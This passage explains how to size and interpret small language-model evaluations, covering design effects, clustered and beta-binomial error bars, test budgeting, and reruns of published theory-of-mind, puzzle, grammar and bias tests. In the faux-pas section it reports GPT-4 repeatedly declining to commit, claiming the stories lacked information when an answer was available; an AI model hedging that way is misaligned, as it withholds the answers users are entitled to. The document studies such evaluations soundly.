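Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent sentences that would carry as much information:

effective sample size = km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

This formula also gave the value of repeated ratings by AI graders. As m increases, the effective sample size approaches k/ρ but never exceeds it. The table shows the effect for five sentences.

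| Variants per sentence | Total answers | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.15 | If ρ = 0.5 | If ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 20 | 14 | 8 | 5 |
| 10 | 50 | 21 | 9 | 5 |
| 40 | 200 | 29 | 10 | 5 |
| No limit | No limit | 33 | 10 | 5 |

A ρ of 0.15 is typical of Humanity's First Exam, and 0.5 is at the low end for MortarBench. At ρ = 0.5, going from 10 to 40 variants for each of five sentences adds 150 answers but less than one effective observation. Using 20 sentences with 10 variants each would give the same total of 200 answers but raise the effective sample size from 10 to 36.

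The 200 answers are much better evidence about these five sentences than about sentences of this kind in general. If a model is right 75% of the time and ρ is 0.5, the standard error of its accuracy is about 2 percentage points for variants of these five sentences and about 14 points for sentences of this kind.

All of this assumes that the sentences are a random sample of their kind. Five sentences by one author probably resemble each other more than they resemble what users write. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 ordinary user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. If the researcher chose the five sentences because a model had failed them, the result is biased as well as imprecise, and correcting for sample size won't remove the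 bias.

### What a perfect score on five sentences rules out

Suppose a model passes all 200 variants. If ρ is 1, so that a model always passes or always fails a whole family, the 200 passes count as only five independent successes. A model that fails a share p of all such sentences passes five random ones with probability (1 − p)⁵, which drops to 5% when p reaches 45%. At 95% confidence, the model could therefore fail up to 45% of new sentences.

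The limit is lower if ρ is lower. The next table uses the same kind of beta-binomial model as the study of AI graders, with a separate failure rate for each sentence.

| Assumed ρ | Highest failure rate compatible with 200 passes on five sentences |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 0.15 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 14% |
| 1 | 45% |

A researcher with a perfect score can't tell which of these rows applies, because estimating ρ requires some failures. Unless the researcher has an estimate from a similar test, the safe limit is 45%. Even when ρ is known, the effective sample size can't replace the number of answers in the usual formula. At ρ = 0.5, that substitution would give a limit of 26% instead of the correct 14%. Kaur recommends beta-binomial intervals for this reason.

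If ρ is 1, all variants of a sentence pass or fail together, so adding variants doesn't lower the upper limit on the failure rate. Lowering the 95% confidence limit to 10% takes 29 different sentences without a failure. Lowering it to 5% takes 59, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

A few sentences can show more when the model fails than when it passes. If it fails all 40 variants of one sentence and passes the other four sentences, the 95% interval for its failure rate on new sentences runs from 0.5% to 72%. That leaves the rate almost unknown, but the result disproves the claim that the model never fails on such sentences. Kaur makes a similar point about safety tests, where one harmful response that testers can reproduce shows that a model can produce it, and no number of harmless responses can rule that out.

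Five sentences can also reveal a large, consistent difference. Suppose each sentence has a partner that requires the same reasoning but lacks the double negative, and the model fails all five sentences and passes all five partners. If the double negative made no difference, then whenever the model failed just one sentence in a pair, it would be equally likely to be either one. The chance that all five failures would be on the sentences with the double negative is then 1/2⁵, or about 3.1%. Using 40 variants of each pair makes the five results more reliable, but it can't lower that 3.1%, because there are still only five pairs.

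### Counting prompts or counting responses

Published counts often leave out the information needed for these calculations. Kaur examined a count from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model's response scored as more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. If prompts are the unit, the failure rate is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

However, Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. Users receive responses, so the share of harmful responses matters more to them than the share of prompts, but the model card doesn't report it. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, the four counted prompts led to between four and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. The model card does report that about half of the sampled responses to one of the four prompts were harmful, which suggests that responses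 to the same prompt are correlated.

The count of failed prompts also depends on the number of runs. A prompt that draws a harmful response 10% of the time has a 10% chance of being counted as failed after one run, 41% after five and over 99% after 50. Two tests with different numbers of runs can therefore give different prompt-level failure rates for the same model. Kaur recommends reporting the unit of analysis, the number of responses per prompt and either ρ or the effective sample size.

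### 5,180 questions from 118 rules

De Silva and colleagues applied the design effect to DiagnosticIQ, their benchmark on industrial maintenance. Experts wrote rules that link sensor readings to possible repairs, and a program turns each rule into multiple-choice questions about which repair fits the readings. The analysis covers 5,180 questions from 118 rules, or about 44 per rule. The reported ICC of 0.87 to 0.91 gives a design effect of about 40, so the 5,180 answers carry as much information as about 130 independent ones.

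Other results in the paper suggest that the true number of independent answers is higher. If a model is 75% accurate and the ICC is 0.9, its accuracy on individual rules should have a standard deviation of about 41 points (the square root of 0.9 × 0.1875). De Silva and colleagues found an average of 22 points. At 75% accuracy, that would correspond to an ICC of about 0.25 and about 450 independent answers. In only 7.3% of the combinations of rule and model were the model's answers all right or all wrong. The paper's confidence intervals based on whole rules are only 3.2 times as wide as the ordinary ones, which implies about 500 independent answers. The reported ICC may describe the reliability of a rule's average over 44 questions, which is much higher than that of a single answer.

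The paper's conclusion about the leading models doesn't depend on the ICC. De Silva and colleagues calculated the difference between the top two models on each rule and tested whether the average difference was zero. The p-value was 0.51, compared with 0.15 when they treated every question as independent, so neither test found a significant difference between the two models.

The choice of unit mattered more for another ranking, based on how often one model was right when another was wrong. Its error bars came from resampling individual questions, and the range for Claude Opus 4.6 (1,711 to 1,742 points) was entirely above the range for GPT-5.4 (1,678 to 1,708). In tests that used whole rules as the unit, no pair among the four closest leading models differed significantly.

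### Error bars for groups of questions

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for families of related questions. These account for correlation without a separate estimate of ρ. The calculation sums the differences between a family's answers and the overall average, then squares that total. It adds the squares for all families, takes the square root, and divides by the number of answers. When a family's answers are right or wrong together, their differences add up instead of cancelling before they are squared, which makes the standard error larger.

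Suppose a model passes all 40 variants of each of four sentences and fails all 40 variants of a fifth, for an accuracy of 80%. The deviations from that average add up to +8 for each passed sentence (40 × 0.2) and −32 for the failed one (40 × −0.8). The squares of these five totals add up to 1,280, so the standard error is √1,280 / 200, or 17.9 percentage points. Treating the 200 answers as independent would give 2.8 points.

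Miller found that the correction can be large with real models. The MGSM benchmark contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, so its groups are families of translations. Its clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, which implies an ICC of about 0.28. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was just over three times the ordinary one. The Python library *evalci* (2026) implements the method. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends it to comparisons of more than two models.

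Clustered standard errors become unreliable when there are few families, because a handful of totals gives a poor estimate of the variation between families. With five families, the standard error is too small on average, and the usual 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side doesn't allow for the uncertainty in the standard error itself. Even if family scores followed a bell curve, the interval would contain the true accuracy only about 85% of the time. If the model passes every variant, the standard error is zero and the interval is a single point at 100%.

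*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a common minimum of about 50 groups. It notes that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises treating results from fewer than about five groups as a description of the cases tested.

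Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the problem on GSM-Symbolic, the benchmark that generates many versions of a mathematics problem from one template. A small open model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, answered each problem 64 times. Qiu repeatedly simulated tests of 100 problems drawn from different numbers of templates, using 16 of the answers to each problem, and checked how often 95% intervals contained the model's score on the full pool. Qiu compared intervals that treated the problems as independent with intervals from resampling whole templates, a method closely related to clustered standard errors.

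| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, treating problems as independent | Coverage, resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

With ten templates, a 10-point difference between two models could easily be due to the choice of templates. Resampling helped, but ten templates are too few to estimate reliably how much templates differ. Qiu then estimated ρ from separate questions and used it to widen the ordinary intervals, which brought their coverage to between 93% and 98% on the tests with fewer templates. For a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, the same correction gave only 76% coverage with ten templates.

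Another option is the beta-binomial model. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, describe a version whose two unknowns are the model's overall accuracy and a number d that controls how much accuracy differs between groups. The ICC equals 1/(1 + d). A program draws thousands of pairs of values from a starting distribution, called a prior, and weights each pair by how likely it makes the observed results. The interval is the range of accuracies that holds the middle 95% of the weight. It can't extend below 0% or above 100%, and it doesn't shrink to a point after a perfect score.

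In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, this was the only method whose intervals had the right coverage at every sample size when questions came in groups. The simulated data came from the method's own prior, which gave it an advantage, but it still generally did at least as well as the standard method when they generated the data differently. Five families provide little information about d, so the interval for a very small test depends heavily on the prior. The default prior gives a 50% chance that the ICC is above 0.59. Researchers with so few sentences should check how much the interval changes under other priors.

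### Dividing a budget among sentences, variants and runs

The best way to divide a fixed number of answers between sentences and variants depends on how consistently the model fails. Suppose two models each have a 5% failure rate, but one fails at random on any sentence while the other fails every variant of 5% of sentences. A test of five sentences with 40 variants each is almost certain to catch at least one failure by the first model, but it has only a 23% chance of including a sentence that the second model fails. A test of 200 different sentences would almost certainly catch failures by both.

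If new sentences cost no more than new variants, using each sentence once therefore gives the most precise average score. In practice, someone has to write each sentence, check it and establish the correct answer. If this costs as much as running c variants, the number of variants per sentence that gives the smallest error for a fixed budget is

m = √[c(1 − ρ)/ρ]

If c is 20, five sentences with 40 variants each cost 300 units: 100 for the sentences and 200 for the answers. When ρ is 0.5, the formula gives an optimum of between four and five variants per sentence. The same budget covers 12 sentences with five variants each, which doubles the effective sample size from 10 to 20. When ρ is 0.15, the optimum is about 11 variants. Ten sentences with ten variants each also cost 300 units and have an effective sample size of 43, compared with 29 for the five-sentence test. The more consistent failures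 are within families, the more of the budget researchers should spend on new sentences rather than on more variants of each sentence.

Reruns have the least effect on the average score. If each of k sentences has m variants of its own and each variant has r runs, the variance of the average is

variance between sentences / k + variance between variants / km + variance between runs / kmr

Adding a sentence reduces all three terms, adding a variant reduces the last two, and adding a rerun reduces only the last. Miller calculates that when questions' success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, answering each question twice cuts the variance by a third and answering it four times cuts it by half. No number of reruns can cut it by more than two thirds. Reruns have no benefit for a model that always gives the same answer to a question.

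Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates this with simulated scores from AI graders. Repeated runs of one grader with one prompt had a reliability of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. When the calculation also included variation between prompts and graders, the reliability of a single score was 0.74. Averaging five runs raised it to 0.78, while averaging four runs spread over two prompts and two graders raised it to 0.88. Because the data are artificial, these numbers illustrate the calculation and are not evidence of how real graders behave.

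Researchers can estimate the variances in a small pilot test before they commit the whole budget. Messing simulated this on 200 MMLU questions, starting with a pilot of 30. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance in the average score, so the plan was to use the other 170 questions before adding new prompts. Asking each question three times with one prompt produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as this plan. Asking each question once with one prompt worked well until the questions ran out, and then the error stopped falling. At larger budgets, adding other prompts cut that remaining error by about half.

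A single faulty variant can distort the results of a pilot study. Messing excluded one prompt that didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, because many responses to it were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. A researcher who trusted that figure would have spent the budget on more prompts instead of more questions.

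Qiu's results show how much the best budget can differ between benchmarks. On GSM-Symbolic, ρ was 0.74 for success rates averaged over 16 attempts, and it would be lower for single answers. Going from five to ten problems per template would lower the standard deviation of the score by only about 2%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, ρ was about 0.04 between tasks from the same project. By the same formula, going from five to ten tasks per project would lower the standard deviation by about 24%. Drawing the tasks from only a few projects still reduces precision, since 40 tasks from two projects provided about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random.

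The design effect alone predicted that GSM-Symbolic scores from ten templates would vary 2.77 times as much as scores from 100, but the measured ratio was 3.52. The 100-template tests used a large share of the available templates, so they overlapped heavily and their scores varied less than the formula assumes. After Qiu allowed for this overlap, the predicted ratio was 3.49.

A pilot also needs enough sentences. With six source questions, Qiu's predictions ranged from 38% too low to 20% too high, while 15 questions narrowed the range to between 11% too low and 16% too high. The 15-question pilot took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 in one full test, so it saves calls only if researchers reuse the estimate. For SWE-bench, public results from three earlier systems were enough to plan the test of a typical new one without extra model calls. But ρ varied from system to system, so researchers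 should estimate it again from the new system's results.

Asking 200 sentences once each gives the most precise average score for 200 answers, but it doesn't show why a model fails, so it can't distinguish Models A, B and C. One compromise is to ask 100 sentences once, then write three more wordings for 20 of them and collect more answers so that each of the four wordings is run twice, for a total of 240 answers. The 100 sentences give the average score, and the 20 families of wordings show how much of the variation comes from sentences, wordings and runs. The 20 sentences have to be chosen at random from all 100, not just from those the model failed.

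## Small published tests that were rerun on variants

Several well-known claims about language models were first based on a few stories, one puzzle or a handful of sentence templates. When other researchers reran the tests on altered versions, some of the reported abilities and failures disappeared.

### False-belief stories

Theory of mind is the ability to track what other people know, believe and want. Psychologists often test it with false-belief stories. In one, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and Sam reads the label without seeing inside, so the right answer is that Sam expects chocolate. In another, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is away, so the right answer is that John will look for the cat in the basket.

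*Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) tested models on 40 theory-of-mind tasks. GPT-3.5 solved 90% of them, about the level of a seven-year-old, and GPT-4 solved 95%.

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) altered two of the 40 stories, each in four ways that should change the answer. In the bag story, the bag was transparent in one version, and Sam filled and labelled it herself in another. In one version of the cat story, the question was about Mark, who had moved the cat. GPT-3.5 completed two sentences about each version, and Ullman recorded the probability of each ending, which gives the same information as many reruns. The original false-belief answer was still the more probable ending in 15 of the 16 cases.

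GPT-3.5 gave some wrong answers a much higher probability than others. When the sentence began "Mark thinks that the cat is in the", it gave the wrong container a probability of 99%. When it began "Mark will look for the cat in the", the wrong container got 54% and the right one 43%. GPT-3.5 succeeded only on the transparent bag variant. Ullman had at first reported a failure there too, but an accidental double space in the earlier prompt had caused it.

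Kosinski's revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), objects that a few failures on two stories can't show how often a model fails. Ullman also mentions trying other alterations but doesn't list them all, so the share that GPT-3.5 got right is unknown.

Kosinski then added controls to all 40 tasks. Each task now had a false-belief story, three versions in which the character knows the truth, and reversed versions of all four (for instance, with popcorn and chocolate swapped). Each of these eight scenarios had two questions, and a model had to answer all 16 correctly to solve the task. GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 60% after the stories were rewritten, and to 20% with the controls. GPT-4's fell from 95% to 75%.

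Part of the drop comes from the stricter scoring. If the 60% required four right answers per task (two questions on the story and two on its reversal), randomly scattered errors at the same rate would leave 13% of tasks solved (0.6⁴) once 16 answers had to be right. GPT-3.5's fall to 20% therefore doesn't show that the controls were especially hard for it. A model with a 98% chance of getting each question right would solve about 72% of tasks, close to GPT-4's score. GPT-4 kept most of its earlier success under the stricter scoring, but GPT-3.5's earlier score can't be taken as evidence of reliable understanding.

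Both models are now old. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested newer ones on seven of Ullman's eight alterations. It used a new story for each, because models may have seen the published ones in training. The table averages the paper's scores, which give half credit for partly correct reasoning or for a mistake that the model corrects when asked to explain.

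| Model | Five of the alterations | Transparent containers, and cat on top of a container instead of inside |
|---|---|---|
| Claude with reasoning | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% |
| Grok 3 mini | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 25% |
| Claude without reasoning | 70% | 0% |

Models no longer have much trouble with most of the alterations, but nearly all of them still fail on two. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these two are easy only for someone who can picture the scene. Each alteration has only one story, so the cause could also be something peculiar to those two stories. New stories can also contain errors. In one about a shoe box, the character can't see inside "the bag", a word apparently left over from the original.

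A model that still passes a theory-of-mind test after the items are rewritten may not be using an ability specific to reasoning about minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, found components in Qwen2.5-14B that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same pattern appeared with stories about a false photograph, which don't require taking anyone's perspective. The study leaves open whether the model also uses some computations specific to beliefs.

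### A failure and a success that both misled

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) used a test about social blunders. In one story, Lisa tells Jill that her curtains are horrible, without knowing that Jill has just bought them. The main question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The right answer to this kind of question is no in every story.

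Each model took the test in 15 separate chats. GPT-4 scored well below people. LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on most of the other tests, scored above people and was perfect in all but one chat. Both results recurred on newly written stories, so they were systematic across runs and content.

Both results were misleading. The GPT models said that the speaker knew in only two of 349 responses. In nearly all their errors, they said the story didn't give enough information. GPT-4 failed because it avoided committing to an answer. When the researchers asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know, it was right every time.

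LLaMA2's success had a different problem, which was that a model could get a perfect score by always answering "no". The researchers wrote six new stories, each in three versions. In one version a remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, in another it suggested that the speaker did, and in the third it was neutral. GPT-4's answers shifted in both directions, as people's did. LLaMA2 answered "didn't know" more often when the remark suggested ignorance, but it didn't distinguish the neutral version from the one in which the speaker seemed to know.

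The comparison rests on 90 answers per model for each version but only six stories, and the significance tests treat the answers as independent.

### The "Alice in Wonderland" puzzle

In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) started from one puzzle: if Alice has N brothers and M sisters, how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They used four pairs of numbers for N and M, and ran each version at least 30 times per model with each of three prompts.

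GPT-4 was right nearly every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost never when she had four sisters and one brother. Chance can't explain a gap that large over 60 runs of each version. On the version with four sisters, the models' most common wrong answer was four, which leaves out Alice, so a majority vote would not have helped. Large differences between versions also appeared with all three prompts and in a similar puzzle about friends.

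The four versions differ in their numbers and in their order, since two mention the brothers first and two mention the sisters first. Nezhurina and colleagues nevertheless argue that the versions are equally difficult because only the numbers change. Order can't fully explain the differences in accuracy, because when the researchers added the redundant sentence "Alice is female", GPT-4o was right almost every time on one version of each order and much less often on the other. It did well when Alice had one or two sisters and worse when she had four or six. Larger numbers may make the puzzle harder for the model, but four versions are too few to establish that.

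As a control, the researchers asked three easier questions about the same kind of family, such as how many girls there are in total. Most models scored close to 100% on every version. These results rule out a general problem with family words or addition. They don't show that the four versions of the original puzzle are equally hard, because scores near 100% leave no room for differences.

A later version of the study included OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, which reliably solved a harder puzzle about cousins. On a puzzle about groups of colleagues, its success rate ranged from below 60% to above 80% across six versions that differed in a single number. This range is only weak evidence of a real difference between the versions. If the true rate were 70% for all six, the best and worst would typically differ by chance by about 21 points with 30 runs each, or 15 points with 60.

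*OpenThoughts* (2025) reran the friends puzzle on models trained to imitate the reasoning of stronger ones. Models with about 32 billion parameters scored much higher on average than the largest earlier models without such training, but as of mid-2025 their success still varied strongly across six versions of the puzzle. Newer models are harder to test with this puzzle because they may have seen it in training, as Nezhurina and colleagues already suspected of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

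*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models, including leading ones of the time, on well-known logic puzzles and altered versions of them. The best models solved nearly all of the original puzzles but did much worse on the altered ones. Prompting for structured thinking narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

### Grammar judgments

In 2023, Dentella, Günther and Leivada reported that language models did poorly when asked whether sentences were grammatical. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), Hu, Mahowald and colleagues kept the sentences but changed how they measured the answer. They checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each minimal pair, a pair of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature.

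According to the summary in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), the models scored at or near 100% on most constructions. The exception was centre embedding, as in "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", on which people also did little better than chance. The differences in probability predicted people's judgments well.

Comparing two sentences is easier than judging one. Suppose a model assigns log probabilities of −40 to a short grammatical sentence and −46 to its ungrammatical partner, and −60 and −66 to a longer pair. It ranks both pairs correctly, but no cut-off separates the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. A model asked directly whether a sentence is grammatical also has to turn what it has learned about grammar into a yes or a no.

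The rerun therefore overturned the conclusion that the models hadn't learned the grammar, but the finding that they answered direct questions badly still stood. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) still found gaps in explicit judgments, especially in smaller models. Models often began by paraphrasing or translating the sentence, which could remove the feature they were supposed to judge.

### Bias scores from sentence templates

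Researchers often measure social bias with templates, which are sentences with gaps for words such as names or occupations. A few templates and a long word list can produce thousands of test sentences, but all of them share the wording of those few templates.

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded templates from earlier studies by hand without changing their meaning. Across four tasks, the effect on the bias score ranged from an 81% fall, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, to a 162% rise, on a task in which the model fills in a missing word. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) reports consistent findings with more models and more varied rewordings.

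The two percentages are extremes, so they don't show how much a typical rewording matters. They also don't show that the models were unbiased. The old wording's score is no more valid than the new one's, so a score from a few templates can't establish how large a bias is or which of two similar models is more biased.

These studies used models from 2022 or earlier, but *Compared to What?* (2026) found a related problem with Llama 3.1 through comparisons with ordinary paraphrases.

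### Whether an alteration is a fair variant

A model may fail an altered story because the alteration made the task harder, or because the story now tests something else. Ullman assumed that the changes to the false-belief stories wouldn't matter to anyone with theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues tried such alterations on 757 people, who failed half of them.

That weakens the case against the models but doesn't eliminate it. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, note that the models did significantly worse than people on the same stories. The useful comparison is between people's and models' success rates on each variant, since a variant that half of people get wrong can still reveal a difference if a model always gets it wrong.

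To answer the transparent-bag version correctly, a model has to know that people can see through clear plastic, as well as how seeing affects belief. In one of Kosinski's controls, Sam opens the bag and looks inside, so the story no longer depends on transparency. In the published example of this control, GPT-4 correctly expected Sam to report popcorn 88.5% of the time. If a model passes this control but fails the transparent-bag version, it probably has trouble with transparency and not with beliefs. But transparency can't explain all of GPT-3.5's failures, because the model also failed when Sam couldn't read and when a trusted friend had told her about the popcorn.

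Putting a scene into words can also change the task. Hu, Sosa and Ullman point out that people watching a scene can ignore a label, whereas readers expect a writer to mention only what matters. If a story describes a transparent bag and then ends with Sam reading the label, readers may infer that she relies on the label. Similarly, in Ullman's version about Mark, the statement that John and Mark don't know what happened while they were away could suggest that someone moved the cat again, though Mark would still have no reason to look in the basket.

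The dispute is also about how much a few failures prove. Ullman compares the model to a machine that gets 100 simple multiplications right but fails on 213 × 261. Ullman argues that one such failure suggests the machine hasn't learned a general method, and that averaging it with the successes would hide this. Kosinski's objection about the overall success rate concerns a different claim, and both can be right, as with the test of five double-negative sentences. The multiplication example also has the same fairness problem as the stories, because people who know the method may still get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads. One failure on a harder problem therefore doesn't show that the machine lacks the method.

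### Questions to ask of a small test

The answers to a few questions can greatly change how much weight a small test deserves:

- **How many original items are there, and how many variants did the researchers try?** A list of failures with no count of the attempts can't give a failure rate.
- **Could a model pass by always giving the same answer?** If so, the test needs matched items with a different right answer.
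- **What else changed?** Word order, spacing and the form of the question can all affect the result. Changing them one at a time, and rerunning the original alongside, shows which of them matters.
- **How did people do on the same variants?** Scores on the original items don't answer this, and neither does the researchers' own sense of what is easy.
- **How many answers does a model need to get right for one point?** A stricter rule lowers the score even if the model makes errors at the same rate.
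- **Could the model have trained on the test?** Hu, Sosa and Ullman recommend openly available models that don't change after release, because a company can update a closed model with the very examples it failed.
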